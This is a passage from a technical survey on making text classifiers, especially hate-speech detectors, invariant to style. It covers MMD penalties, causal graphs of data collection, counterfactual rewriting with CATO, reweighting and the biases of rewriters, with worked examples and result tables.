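0.4r + 0.6p = 0.1r + 0.9p,

which gives r = p. Such a classifier flags harmless posts as often as toxic ones.

### The penalties

To push a classifier towards one of the conditions, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty is a distance between two sets of predictions called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It uses a function k that measures how similar two predictions are. If a and a′ are predictions for random texts with Z = 0, and b and b′ are predictions for random texts with Z = 1, then

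MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b),

where E is the average. The distance is large when predictions are more similar within groups than between them. For a suitable k, it is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of predictions. In the simplest case, k is 1 for two equal yes/no predictions and 0 for unequal ones, and MMD² is then twice the squared difference in flag rates. For the perfect classifier above, that is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

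The *flag-rate penalty* is the MMD between all texts with Z = 0 and all texts with Z = 1. The *error-rate penalty* is the sum of the MMDs computed separately for each label, so it is zero for the perfect classifier. Veitch and colleagues weighted the penalty relative to ordinary accuracy by a number λ, trying values from 0 to 128. They measured similarity with a Gaussian function of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and computed the penalty on each batch of 1,024 texts during training.

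Later work extends this to variables with many values. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the flag-rate penalty to reward models, with answer length as Z. It sorts the lengths into bins and adds up the MMD over all pairs of bins. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) presents CIRCE, a penalty on dependence given the label that needs a third as many regressions as an earlier measure called HSCIC. Where counterfactual pairs exist, a penalty can also directly compare the two predictions in each pair.

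### Why meeting the condition is not enough

A classifier can meet both conditions without being invariant, because the conditions concern groups of texts and invariance concerns each text. For example, a classifier might flag rude posts about football and polite posts about politics. If each combination of style and label is split evenly between the two topics, the classifier flags half of the rude posts and half of the polite ones, so it meets both conditions. Yet changing the style of any post changes its prediction. Veitch and colleagues also mention that independence can be misleading when some values of Z are missing from the training data, or when the graph leaves out a common cause of Z and the text.

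Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that the gap can be as wide as in the football example. No set of independence conditions gives any lower bound on how often a yes/no classifier makes the same prediction for X(z) and X(z′). They also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it uses no variable that Z affects. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. Outside these exceptions, if Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant.

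This is a serious problem for text, since style may influence every word a person writes. However, the result covers only exact invariance, and a classifier that reacts less to style is useful even if it isn't fully invariant. Experiments are needed to determine whether the penalties produce such a classifier.

### Experiments on reviews and inference

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in all their tests. In the first, they added a marker to Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. A coin flip for each review decided whether every "the" and "and" in it ended in "xxxxx" or "yyyyy". The label was whether the reviewer had given at least four stars. The team then selected reviews so that marker and label agreed in only 30% of them, which made the marker useful for predicting the label. Reviewers write to explain their score, so the label causes the text, and the error-rate penalty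 should be the right one.

To test invariance, the team swapped the markers and counted how often the predicted label flipped. The error-rate penalty reduced flips to 1.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. With the flag-rate penalty, the lowest flip rate was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell because the share of positive reviews was 30% with one marker and 70% with the other. By the same calculation as for the two dialects, a classifier with equal flag rates must misclassify at least 20% of the reviews.

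The second test used real sentiment as Z, with star ratings as a proxy. The team used helpfulness votes for a label that the text causes, and whether the product was tagged "Clothing" for a label that causes the text. They created the correlation with sentiment by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews in the helpfulness task, and by choosing which reviews to keep in the category task. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In both datasets, the penalty that matched the graph made BERT less sensitive to the swap. On the category task, the flag-rate penalty made it more sensitive than it was with no penalty.

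The team used the same reviews to test performance on new data. Sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training reviews, and the test sets had other levels of agreement. Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply as agreement rose, and on the helpfulness task it was below chance once agreement reached 80%. The matching penalty made accuracy much steadier but lowered it somewhat on data like the training data, where the correlation still helped.

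The third test used natural language inference on MNLI, and Z was whether the second sentence contained a negation word. The annotators had written sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues split the data by label and negation and measured accuracy in the worst group. The error-rate penalty raised that accuracy substantially and lowered overall accuracy only slightly, while the flag-rate penalty did not improve it. Too large a penalty made BERT give every pair the same label, which reduced the worst group's accuracy to zero.

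These results support the theory, but the team created the spurious correlation in two of the three tests, and none of the tests used harmful text. All three also depend on a reliable record of Z. A star rating is a fair record of sentiment, but few hate-speech datasets include a comparable record of tone or explicitness.

### When invariance helps on new sources

Veitch and colleagues also prove a theorem about new sources. They call two sources *causally compatible* if both follow the same causal graph and have the same share of each label, and differ only in the confounder or in how somebody selected the texts. Take the invariant classifier with the lowest average loss on the training source. It also has the lowest average loss of all invariant classifiers on every compatible source, if one of these holds:

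- the label causes the text;
- the text causes the label, there is no confounder, and the association is purely spurious;
- the text causes the label, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the style-free part and the confounder have separate, additive effects on the label.

The additive effects in the last case rule out a confounder that changes what the content implies. If the same remark counts as an insult on one forum but banter on another, no classifier can learn the second forum's rule from the first forum's data.

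Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a short argument for why equal error rates help when the label causes the text. Let R_zy be the average loss on texts with style z and label y. The average loss on a whole source is then

Σ_y P(y) [P(Z=0 | y) R_0y + P(Z=1 | y) R_1y].

Equal error rates make R_0y and R_1y the same, so the bracket has the same value for any distribution of styles. For example, the result stays the same if harmful posts shift from rude to polite wording. Equal flag rates alone don't guarantee this.

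Two of the assumptions look doubtful for harmful text. One is that the share of harmful posts stays the same, but it is 54% in DynaHate and 21% in AbuseEval, which define harm differently. The other is that the style-free part contains enough information to predict the label. Makar and D'Amour warn against settings where Z strongly changes how the label shows up in the data, such as heart traces of children and adults. Hate may be such a case, since slurs and insinuations share few words. Most of the evidence would then be in the mixed part, which an invariant classifier cannot use.

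### When invariance discards useful information

The mixed part can be informative on every source. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, the text consists of one feature that is present only when Y and Z are both 1. It could be a slur that appears only in posts that are both hateful and blunt. An invariant classifier must ignore the slur, because the same writer would have left it out of a politer version of the post. If half the posts are hateful and half of each kind are blunt, the rule "flag the slur" is right on 75% of posts, while a constant prediction is right on 50%. The rule never flags a harmless post on any source. Invariance is therefore not always the best protection against the worst possible source. Veitch and colleagues prove that it is the best protection when the theorem's conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, the mixed part adds no information about the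 label, and every value of Z occurs with more than one label.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a related distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. The director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" in an inference pair scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model must use it but not rely on it alone. By this standard, full invariance to negation in MNLI would be a mistake, even though a moderate penalty helped the worst group. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt the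 model's performance.

Profanity is often a necessary feature too, at least for labels that cover insults. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) therefore estimate how much a feature affects the label and train the classifier to match that effect instead of removing it. They tested this on CivilComments toxicity labels, with the word "kill" as the feature, and on IMDb film reviews, with a numerical rating in the text as the feature. They compared BERT's overall accuracy with its average accuracy across four groups, one for each combination of label and feature.

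| Training | CivilComments, overall | CivilComments, group average | IMDb, overall | IMDb, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.4 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Effect forced to zero | 78.9 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Effect set to the estimate | 79.7 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |

On CivilComments, the estimated effect did better than a zero effect on both measures, but by less than one percentage point. On IMDb, a zero effect gave the higher group average. The choice seems to matter less than the theory suggests, at least for single words.

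In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) also limit invariance to cases where it makes sense. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether that difference affects what a correct answer needs. They trained the model to give equally good answers to both prompts only when it doesn't. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant. A classifier for harmful text would similarly need to be invariant to dialect, for example, but not to whether a post contains a threat.

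### Which graph fits harmful text

In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) treat whichever of the text and label came first, and was the basis for the other, as the cause. In most datasets of harmful text, annotators read existing posts and labelled them, so the text causes the label. Bansal and Sharma assume the same direction for toxicity and treat the writer's intent as a cause of the text.

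However, hate is often defined as a cause of the text. The guidelines in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) define it by the author's intention to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred, which precedes the text, but crowd workers assign the label afterwards. Jin and colleagues note that the causal direction in a dataset of intents depends on whether the author or somebody else supplies the intent. By the same rule, the label should count as the cause in DynaHate, where annotators set out to write hateful or harmless texts, though this is an inference.

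Which penalty to use depends on why style and label are correlated, as well as on the direction of cause. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) match three common reasons for the correlation to three conditions. They assume that effects never cancel out exactly, though they do in the football example.

- *Measurement error*: Z affects the recorded label but not the true one. Invariance then matches equal flag rates.
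- *Selection on the label*: whether a text enters the dataset depends on Z and the label. Invariance then matches equal error rates.
- *Selection on predictors*: whether a text enters the dataset depends on Z and on features that cause the label. Invariance then matches a third condition, calibration, which we can call *equal precision*: among texts with the same prediction, the share of harmful ones is the same for every value of Z.

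They checked this on census data about income, with an artificial group variable and one artificial bias at a time. These are the gaps between the two groups for an invariant classifier, where zero means that it meets the condition exactly:

| Bias in the data | Gap in flag rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
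| Selection on predictors | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The experiment used no text, so applying this to harmful text is an inference. Annotators who read one dialect as more toxic than it is introduce measurement error. Suppose that only 100 posts in each of the two dialects are really toxic, and annotators wrongly mark another 300 in dialect A. The recorded shares are again 40% and 10%. A classifier that makes no mistakes would have the same flag rate, 10%, in both dialects. It would disagree with the recorded labels on 300 of 2,000 posts, the same 15% as before, but this time the errors are in the labels. Its recall, measured by those labels, would be 25% in A and 100% in B, so the error-rate penalty would push it towards repeating the annotators' mistakes.

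Collecting posts by keyword probably counts as selection on predictors, because a search term picks posts by their wording, which depends on both content and style, before anyone has labeled them. According to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), most hate-speech datasets are collected this way. Neither of Veitch and colleagues' penalties targets equal precision. If researchers later balance the dataset, for example by keeping fewer harmless posts in one dialect, they select on the label.

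Mixing platforms creates another problem. On one forum, half the posts are hateful and 80% are rude, and on another, 10% are hateful and 20% are rude, with no link between hate and rudeness on either. If we pool equal numbers of posts from both, 42% of the rude posts are hateful, compared with 18% of the polite ones. A perfect classifier then has different flag rates for rude and polite posts in the pooled data, but equal flag rates on each forum. A classifier that uses only content but makes mistakes may also have different error rates for rude and polite posts in the pooled data, since one forum can have more borderline posts than the other.

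This is the graph from the beginning, where the source influences both content and style. It matches neither of the graphs from Veitch and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method discards too much information when Z and the style-free part share a common cause. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that only conditions applied within each source remain valid here, and that no method with a single fixed condition can work for every kind of correlation.

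Zhao and colleagues assume another causal structure for hate speech. The writer's true motivation causes the label, and an unobserved context, such as how strictly a platform moderates, influences the style, the target and the label. If style depends on the context but not on the true motivation, a classifier that relied only on the motivation would flag all styles at the same rate, but its error rates might differ across styles.

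The data are usually not enough to identify the right structure. Kaur and colleagues show that, when source and content correlate, observed data do not distinguish a confounder from selection or from a direct effect of the label, so choosing a structure requires knowing how the dataset was made. A typical hate-speech dataset combines keyword search, several communities and fallible annotators, and no single condition fits it exactly. Requiring equal error rates within each source seems the safest choice if the labels are reliable, because a perfect classifier always meets that requirement. If the annotators reacted to style, relabelling a sample with more context would have to come before applying any penalty.

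## Estimating how a text would read in another style

The penalties in the previous section compare groups of texts, so they can't guarantee that a classifier treats each text the same in every style. Training on style-changing pairs addresses each text directly, but it requires a version of the text that nobody wrote. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, treat that version as an unseen quantity and estimate it with methods from causal inference. Their system, CATO, works on clinical notes. In HealthITAnalytics' *Data Augmentation May Improve LLM Generalization on Clinical Notes*, Wald described the question they put to a language model: "How would this note look had Dr. Beth written it?"

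Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers. This creates a spurious correlation in these notes, so a classifier can learn to recognise the caregiver instead of the condition.

### The graph and the averaged loss

In the letters of the report's first graph, with the caregiver's identity as the style S, CATO assumes this structure:

```
    S ←· · ·→ Y
     ↘        ↓
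       X ←─── C
```

The condition Y determines the content C, which is all the information about the condition in the note X that doesn't depend on who wrote it. The dotted arrow is a correlation between caregiver and condition that may differ at another hospital. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) had used the same graph for objects in photographs, with the background as S.

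Suppose there are N notes and K caregivers. If x̂ᵢ(s) is the estimate of note i as caregiver s would have written it, CATO trains the classifier f to minimise

(1/NK) Σᵢ Σₛ loss(f(x̂ᵢ(s)), yᵢ).

Each note appears K times with the same label, once in each caregiver's style, and the version for its actual author is the original. Every style is therefore equally common under every label. If the estimates are perfect and N is large, the average loss over all versions equals the average loss in a *balanced population*, where caregivers are equally common and uncorrelated with conditions.

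The balanced population is a good target because of a result about the worst case. Take all populations that fit the graph and differ only in how style correlates with the label. Lemma 1 states that the best classifier for the balanced population has the same error rate in all of them, and that no classifier has a lower worst-case error rate. The proof has three steps:

1. In the balanced population, style carries no information about the label, so the best classifier uses only content.
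2. Content and label are related in the same way in every population, so this classifier's error rate is the same everywhere.
3. Any other classifier does at least as badly in the balanced population, which is itself one of the populations considered.

### What the method assumes

Lemma 1 requires that content be recoverable from the text, which fails if a style hides content. For example, if one caregiver never mentions blood pressure, no classifier can recover it from that caregiver's notes. The requirement also fails in the previous section's example, where a slur appears only in posts that are both hateful and blunt, so a polite hateful post looks just like a harmless one.

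Estimating the unwritten notes takes two more assumptions, and both involve background variables M, such as vital signs, medication and lab results. The first is that M accounts for who wrote what. In symbols, X(s) ⊥ S | M: among patients with the same M, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to how a note would have read in any given style. The distribution of notes in style s is then

P(X(s)) = Σₘ P(X | S = s, M = m) P(M = m).

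For example, suppose half of all patients have high blood pressure, but 80% of Beth's patients do. She mentions blood pressure in 90% of her notes on those patients and in 10% of her notes on other patients. Overall, 74% of her notes mention it (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If she wrote about every patient, only 50% of her notes would mention it (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). A rewriter that imitated Beth's notes would mention blood pressure too often and would have to make up the values. With the vital signs in M, it can imitate her notes on similar patients and use the real values.

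M must also include the label, because caregivers and conditions are correlated. The label is available since only the rewriter uses M, and the rewriter works only on training data.

The second assumption is that writers overlap, meaning that each caregiver has written about every kind of patient. The published version requires only that every value of M occur, but the formula above needs notes by caregiver s for each of those values. If Beth has never treated pneumonia, nobody can observe how she writes about it, and the rewriter has to extrapolate from her other notes.

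These assumptions are harder to defend for social media. M would need to cover a post's topic, its target and the conversation it belongs to, and the usual hate-speech datasets contain little of this information. However, augmentation depends less than the penalties do on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Feder, Wald and colleagues cite a theorem by Wang and Veitch that counterfactual augmentation finds the best invariant classifier for the training data in both cases, provided the association is purely spurious.

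### Two ways to estimate the missing text

One version of CATO prompts a language model with matched examples. To rewrite a note in Beth's style, the program finds notes she wrote about patients with similar background variables and the same label, puts them in the prompt, and asks the model to rewrite the original in their style. Because the examples concern similar patients, the features they share with each other but not with the original should mostly be Beth's style.

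The other version never produces a readable text. It works on the vectors that a language model computes from the notes, and it borrows *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics. It needs two notes per patient: a progress note written during the stay, and the discharge summary that the classifier will use. For patient i, the program finds a matching patient j who had the same caregiver at first but whose discharge summary is by Beth. It then estimates

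x̂ᵢ(Beth) = (progress note of i) + (discharge summary of j − progress note of j).

Suppose a vector has two numbers, severity and terseness. Patient j's notes go from (4, 1) to (2, 5), a change of (−2, +4). If patient i's progress note is (3, 1), adding the same change gives an estimate of (1, 5) for a summary by Beth.

This estimate is correct if both patients' notes would have changed by the same amount under the same caregiver, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The change in patient j's notes reflects j's recovery as well as Beth's style, so if the patients are poorly matched, patient i's estimated note will reflect a recovery that isn't i's own. The method also needs two notes on each case, so it suits hospitals much better than forums. For forum posts, the prompting version is more practical.

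### Reweighting as a rival

Rewriting isn't the only way to reach the balanced population. *Reweighting* leaves the texts alone and multiplies each text's loss by a weight. For a text with label y and style s, Makar and colleagues use

w(y, s) = P(y) P(s) / P(y, s),

which is large for combinations that are rarer than they would be if style and label were unrelated. This takes no rewriter and no background variables, only a record of each text's style.

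Weighting the texts makes the estimates less precise. Suppose half of 1,000 texts are harmful, half are rude, and in 95% of them rudeness and harm are either both present or both absent. Each of the 950 typical texts gets a weight of 0.53 and each of the 50 exceptions a weight of 10, so each group has a total weight of 500. Half of the training signal then comes from only 50 texts, so their peculiarities strongly affect what the classifier learns.

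In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) show that the precision depends on the average squared weight, here 0.95 × 0.53² + 0.05 × 10² ≈ 5.26. Dividing 1,000 by this number gives an *effective sample size* of 190: the weighted average is roughly as precise as a plain average over 190 texts from the balanced population. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, refer to small effective samples as the usual explanation for failures of reweighting. With balanced labels and styles, the loss of precision grows quickly as the correlation gets stronger:

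| Texts where style and label agree | Exceptions per 1,000 texts | Weight of an exception | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 300 | 1.7 | 840 |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 95% | 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 40 |

In a two-dimensional example from Cortes and colleagues, the training data rarely cover the target population, and a reweighted classifier still has an error rate close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

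Weights can also lose their effect in deep neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that they affect the network early in training, but that this effect fades if the network can separate the classes in the training data. This is probably because a network that already fits every training text has almost no loss left for the weights to multiply. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that very large models did poorly on minority groups even when those groups had higher weights, but that discarding part of the majority worked. In the example above, that would mean keeping 100 of the 1,000 texts, 25 for each combination of style and label.

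Makar and colleagues combine the weights with an MMD penalty that makes the model's internal features similar across styles. The penalty makes the results more stable than they are with weights alone. Without the weights, the penalty biases the results, because it pushes the model to flag every style at the same rate, which conflicts with accuracy whenever style and label correlate. Weighting the data removes that correlation, and with it the conflict.

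Like CATO, reweighting requires overlap. If a dataset contains no polite hateful posts, there are none to weight more heavily. A language model could still generate some using what it learned about polite writing in general during training, but the result would then depend on that training rather than on the dataset.

### The cost of a bad rewriter

With a perfect rewriter, each of the 1,000 texts is available in every style and all of them count equally, so the precision is that of 1,000 texts and not 190. It doesn't rise to that of 2,000 or more, because Feder, Wald and colleagues stress that the copies are not additional independent examples. A real rewriter makes mistakes, and Lemma 2 adds their cost to the bound. For any given classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

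error in the balanced population ≤ error on the augmented training set + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ.

D measures how far the rewritten texts are from real ones. For each style, it takes the largest difference between the probabilities that real and rewritten texts fall into any given set of texts, and then averages over styles. λ is the sum of two error rates of the ideal classifier, one on real texts from the balanced population and one on the rewritten texts. (The main text of the paper defines λ differently, but this is the definition that the proof supports.)

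D and λ measure different mistakes. Stilted rewrites increase D. If a rewriter swaps the content of harmful and harmless posts in a dataset with equal numbers of both, the overall mix of texts can stay the same, leaving D at zero. But nearly every rewritten text has the wrong label, so λ is close to 1. We can estimate D by comparing rewritten notes with real notes by the same caregiver about similar patients, but detecting the swap requires checking the labels.

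The comparison with reweighting depends on the size of the dataset. At 95% confidence and with 1,000 texts, the square-root term is 5.5 percentage points. The corresponding bound by Cortes and colleagues gives reweighting a margin of about 20 points in the example with 95% agreement. Augmentation therefore has the better guarantee as long as D and λ add up to less than about 14 points. With 100,000 texts, the margins shrink to 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the rewriter's mistakes may cost little more than 1 point. More data reduces the random error of both methods but leaves D and λ as they are. (The formula for reweighting that Feder, Wald and colleagues print has the two distributions the wrong way round. It gives 1.81 where Cortes and colleagues' formula gives 5.26, which understates the advantage of augmentation.)

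Few real rewriters would meet even the looser requirement. BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, which implies a distance of at least 0.55 when there are equal numbers of both. A bound that allows an error rate above 55% is useless in practice. The proof also works with a smaller distance that counts only differences that could affect the classifiers under consideration, but that distance is harder to measure. The bound is more useful for identifying possible sources of error than for predicting the error rate.

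Machine rewriting changes meaning often enough to matter. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked 282 machine-rewritten claims and judged 81.8% of them consistent with the original. They often disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning, with an agreement score of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Results on clinical notes

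Feder, Wald and colleagues trained PubMED BERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on notes from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital. They tested it on notes from other institutions, which have different caregivers and different links between caregivers and conditions. They used the difference-in-differences version and matched patients by medication and lab results.

The main task was to find medical conditions in the notes. Out of domain, CATO raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs. Reweighting, the MMD penalty and two other methods for robust training also helped, but less. "Naive" augmentation, in which a language model wrote more examples, was the only method that helped in-domain. It helped least out of domain, so extra machine-written text alone does not explain CATO's gain. Results were similar for a second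 task, dividing notes into sections.

The gain was smaller on a third task, which was to find personal details that remain in a note after removal of names, dates and addresses:

| Training | In-domain F1 | Out-of-domain precision | Out-of-domain recall | Out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 53.3 | 90.1 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 56.8 | 91.4 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 79.8 | 56.2 | 91.5 | 69.6 |
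| Naive augmentation | 80.4 | 52.9 | 89.6 | 66.5 |
| CATO | 79.7 | 59.8 | 90.2 | 71.9 |

CATO beats reweighting by 1.9 points here, which may not justify the extra work. These tests show better performance on new sources, but hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment and templates, so less reliance on style may not be the only reason for the improvement.

### Restaurant reviews and a simulation

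In a second experiment, the team deliberately introduced the spurious correlation. They used 1,755 short restaurant reviews, labeled by whether the diner gave at least three of five stars. The style feature was whether a review mentioned the food, as a sign of how detailed the reviewer tends to be. In one version of the data, the team selected reviews so that this feature and the label had a correlation of 0.72. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, and GPT-4 rewrote the reviews.

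| Training | Added texts | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, planted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Matching on ratings only | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

For naive augmentation, GPT-4 rewrote one random review in the style of another, which lowered accuracy on both versions. The next method paired reviews with the same ratings, but when both or neither mentioned the food, the rewrite changed little that mattered. CATO used only pairs in which one review mentioned the food and the other didn't. It also added more than twice as many texts as either alternative, which may explain some of its lead.

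The background variables are essential for adding a remark about food to a review that has none. The dataset's separate food rating shows whether the diner liked the food. Without it, GPT-4 would have to infer an opinion from the rest of the review. It is also debatable whether mentioning the food is a matter of style, since it changes what a review says.

A simulation tested how accurate rewrites have to be. Each of 600 training examples had 10 content features and 300 style features, with eight styles. A perfect rewrite moves the style features from one style's average to another's, while a corrupted one moves them only part of the way. With a strong spurious correlation, augmentation still beat reweighting when rewrites covered an average of 20% of the distance. As the training set grew, reweighting kept improving while augmentation levelled off, and reweighting eventually overtook augmentation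 with the 20% rewrites. This pattern matches the bounds. However, the corruption leaves the content features untouched, so every rewrite keeps the correct label, which human and machine rewriters can't guarantee.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Language models also change things unrelated to the requested style. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is told to change. These corrections biased their measurements of how a single property of a text affects a reward model's score. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to make each of these reviews start with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which seems to show that the reward model gives lower scores to texts that start with a vowel. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with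 a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole difference came from the typos.

Their remedy is to rewrite every text twice and compare the two rewrites, so that both have corrected spelling. This gives the right average effect if the unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the property being measured. In the test with the typos, the true effect should be about zero. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero as typos were added.

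The same idea suggests a weakness in CATO's training set, although this is an inference that neither team tested. If the 1,000 posts in which rudeness and harm agree 95% of the time are each given a copy in the other style, rudeness and harm become unrelated overall. But the originals are human-written and the copies machine-written, and among the copies, 95% of the polite posts are harmful. A neural network that can recognise machine-written text could learn to associate rudeness with harm in human posts and politeness with harm in the copies. It would then react to style in real posts just as before. Training on machine-written versions of each post in both styles, including its original style, would remove this clue.

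*Compared to What?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that the effect of politeness is not uniquely defined. An instruction such as "make this polite" can be carried out in many ways, each of which also changes vocabulary, sentence structure and word frequencies. The paper lists three remedies: define the change more narrowly, check that the result is stable across different wordings, or accept an average over them. For augmentation, the second and third would mean using several rewrites per style.

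### When the rewriter guesses what the writer meant

A rewriter has to interpret a text before rewriting it, even if it follows its instructions perfectly. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) study rewriters, human or machine, that choose the most likely interpretation, which they call *context-guessing machines*. They prove that training on such rewrites does not, in general, make a classifier counterfactually invariant.

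Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. It should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. Half of the reviewers did, and 90% are straightforward while 10% are sarcastic:

| Reviewer | Opinion of the product | Tone of the review | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | likes it | positive | 45% |
| Straightforward | dislikes it | negative | 45% |
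| Sarcastic | likes it | neutral | 5% |
| Sarcastic | dislikes it | positive | 5% |

The probability that a positive review comes from a satisfied reviewer is thus 45/50 = 0.9. If the reviewer had held the opposite opinion, the review's tone would have been negative for a straightforward reviewer and neutral for a sarcastic one. An invariant classifier must therefore treat all three tones alike. A rewriter that always assumes a satisfied reviewer produces only negative versions of positive reviews, so the classifier doesn't learn from these pairs to treat neutral reviews like the other two.

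The failure in this example occurs only if the training data lack neutral reviews or the rewriter misreads them too. In the table, only a sarcastic reviewer who likes the product writes a neutral review, and that person would have written a positive one if they had disliked it. The same rewriter can therefore supply the missing link between the two reviews by starting from the neutral one. In practice, the rewriter is likely to misread neutral reviews, because many straightforward people also write them.

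The proof uses a numerical example without this gap. A text is a number X = Z + 2U, where Z is the unwanted variable, with values −1 and 1, and U is the writer's type, with values −1, 0 and 1 and probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The text X = 1 comes from Z = −1 and U = 1 with probability 2/3, or from Z = 1 and U = 0 with probability 1/3. The rewriter uses the more likely case and changes Z to 1, which produces X = 3. In the same way, it turns X = −1 into X = −3. A classifier trained on these pairs treats 1 like 3 and −1 like −3, but it can still treat 1 and −1 differently, even though they differ only in Z for a writer with U = 0. The rewriter never pairs these two texts because U = 0 is the less likely case for both.

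Mouli and colleagues propose sampling interpretations in proportion to their probability, or showing annotators all the likely ones. With sampling, if about 10% of positive reviews are sarcastic, a rewriter given 1,000 of them would treat about 100 as sarcastic and the rest as sincere. This requires a reasonable estimate of how common sarcasm is, which the text alone may not provide.

Irony in hateful posts is probably harder to handle than sarcasm in reviews, though Mouli and colleagues discuss only the reviews. In their example, a review is equally helpful whether or not it is sarcastic, so a wrong guess about sarcasm leaves the label correct. But whether a post praising an ethnic group is hateful depends on whether the praise is mocking. If a rewriter misreads mocking praise as sincere, it will produce plain, friendly praise, which CATO would add to the training data labeled as hateful.

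Sampling interpretations without regard to the label would only reduce the number of such mistakes. It would work better to give the rewriter the label, as CATO does. Suppose 90% of posts with a certain kind of praise are sincere, and annotators mark 1% of the sincere posts and 80% of the ironic ones as hateful. Among the posts they marked as hateful, the share of ironic ones is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90.

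Knowing the label thus raises the probability of irony from 10% to 90%, and the rewriter can put the hostility into plain words. The label doesn't help with the 20% of ironic posts that the annotators took at face value. Only about 2% of posts marked harmless are ironic, so a rewriter would almost always treat them as sincere too, and training on its friendly versions would teach the classifier to pass the irony that the annotators missed.

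## Producing the edits and checking their labels

CATO's rewriter only had to preserve a label that annotators had already assigned. A label-changing edit needs a new label, and many systems assign the opposite one without checking. An edit that doesn't change the text's class therefore enters the training data mislabeled.

Human edits can be good, but they are expensive. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each film review, and at that rate 13,500 edits would cost almost $8,800. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) paid $162 to have ChatGPT write three edits for each of about 13,500 texts, and that sum also covered labelling about 100,000 other texts.

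### Methods for writing an edit

The table shows what several methods might do with the sentence "Women are too emotional to run a company". The results are made-up illustrations.

| Method | Possible result | Still sexist? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | Women are too unemotional to run a company. | Yes |
| Controlled generator, set to replace a word | Women are too emotional to run a school. | Yes |
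| Controlled generator, set to negate | Women are not too emotional to run a company. | No |
| Retrieve a related text and edit | Women run some of the best companies in this town. | No |
| Longer rewrite that keeps some words | My aunt runs a company, and her staff got quite emotional when she talked about retiring. | No |
| Prompt a language model | People of any gender can run a company. | No |

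*Word substitution* is the simplest method. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated it for reviews:

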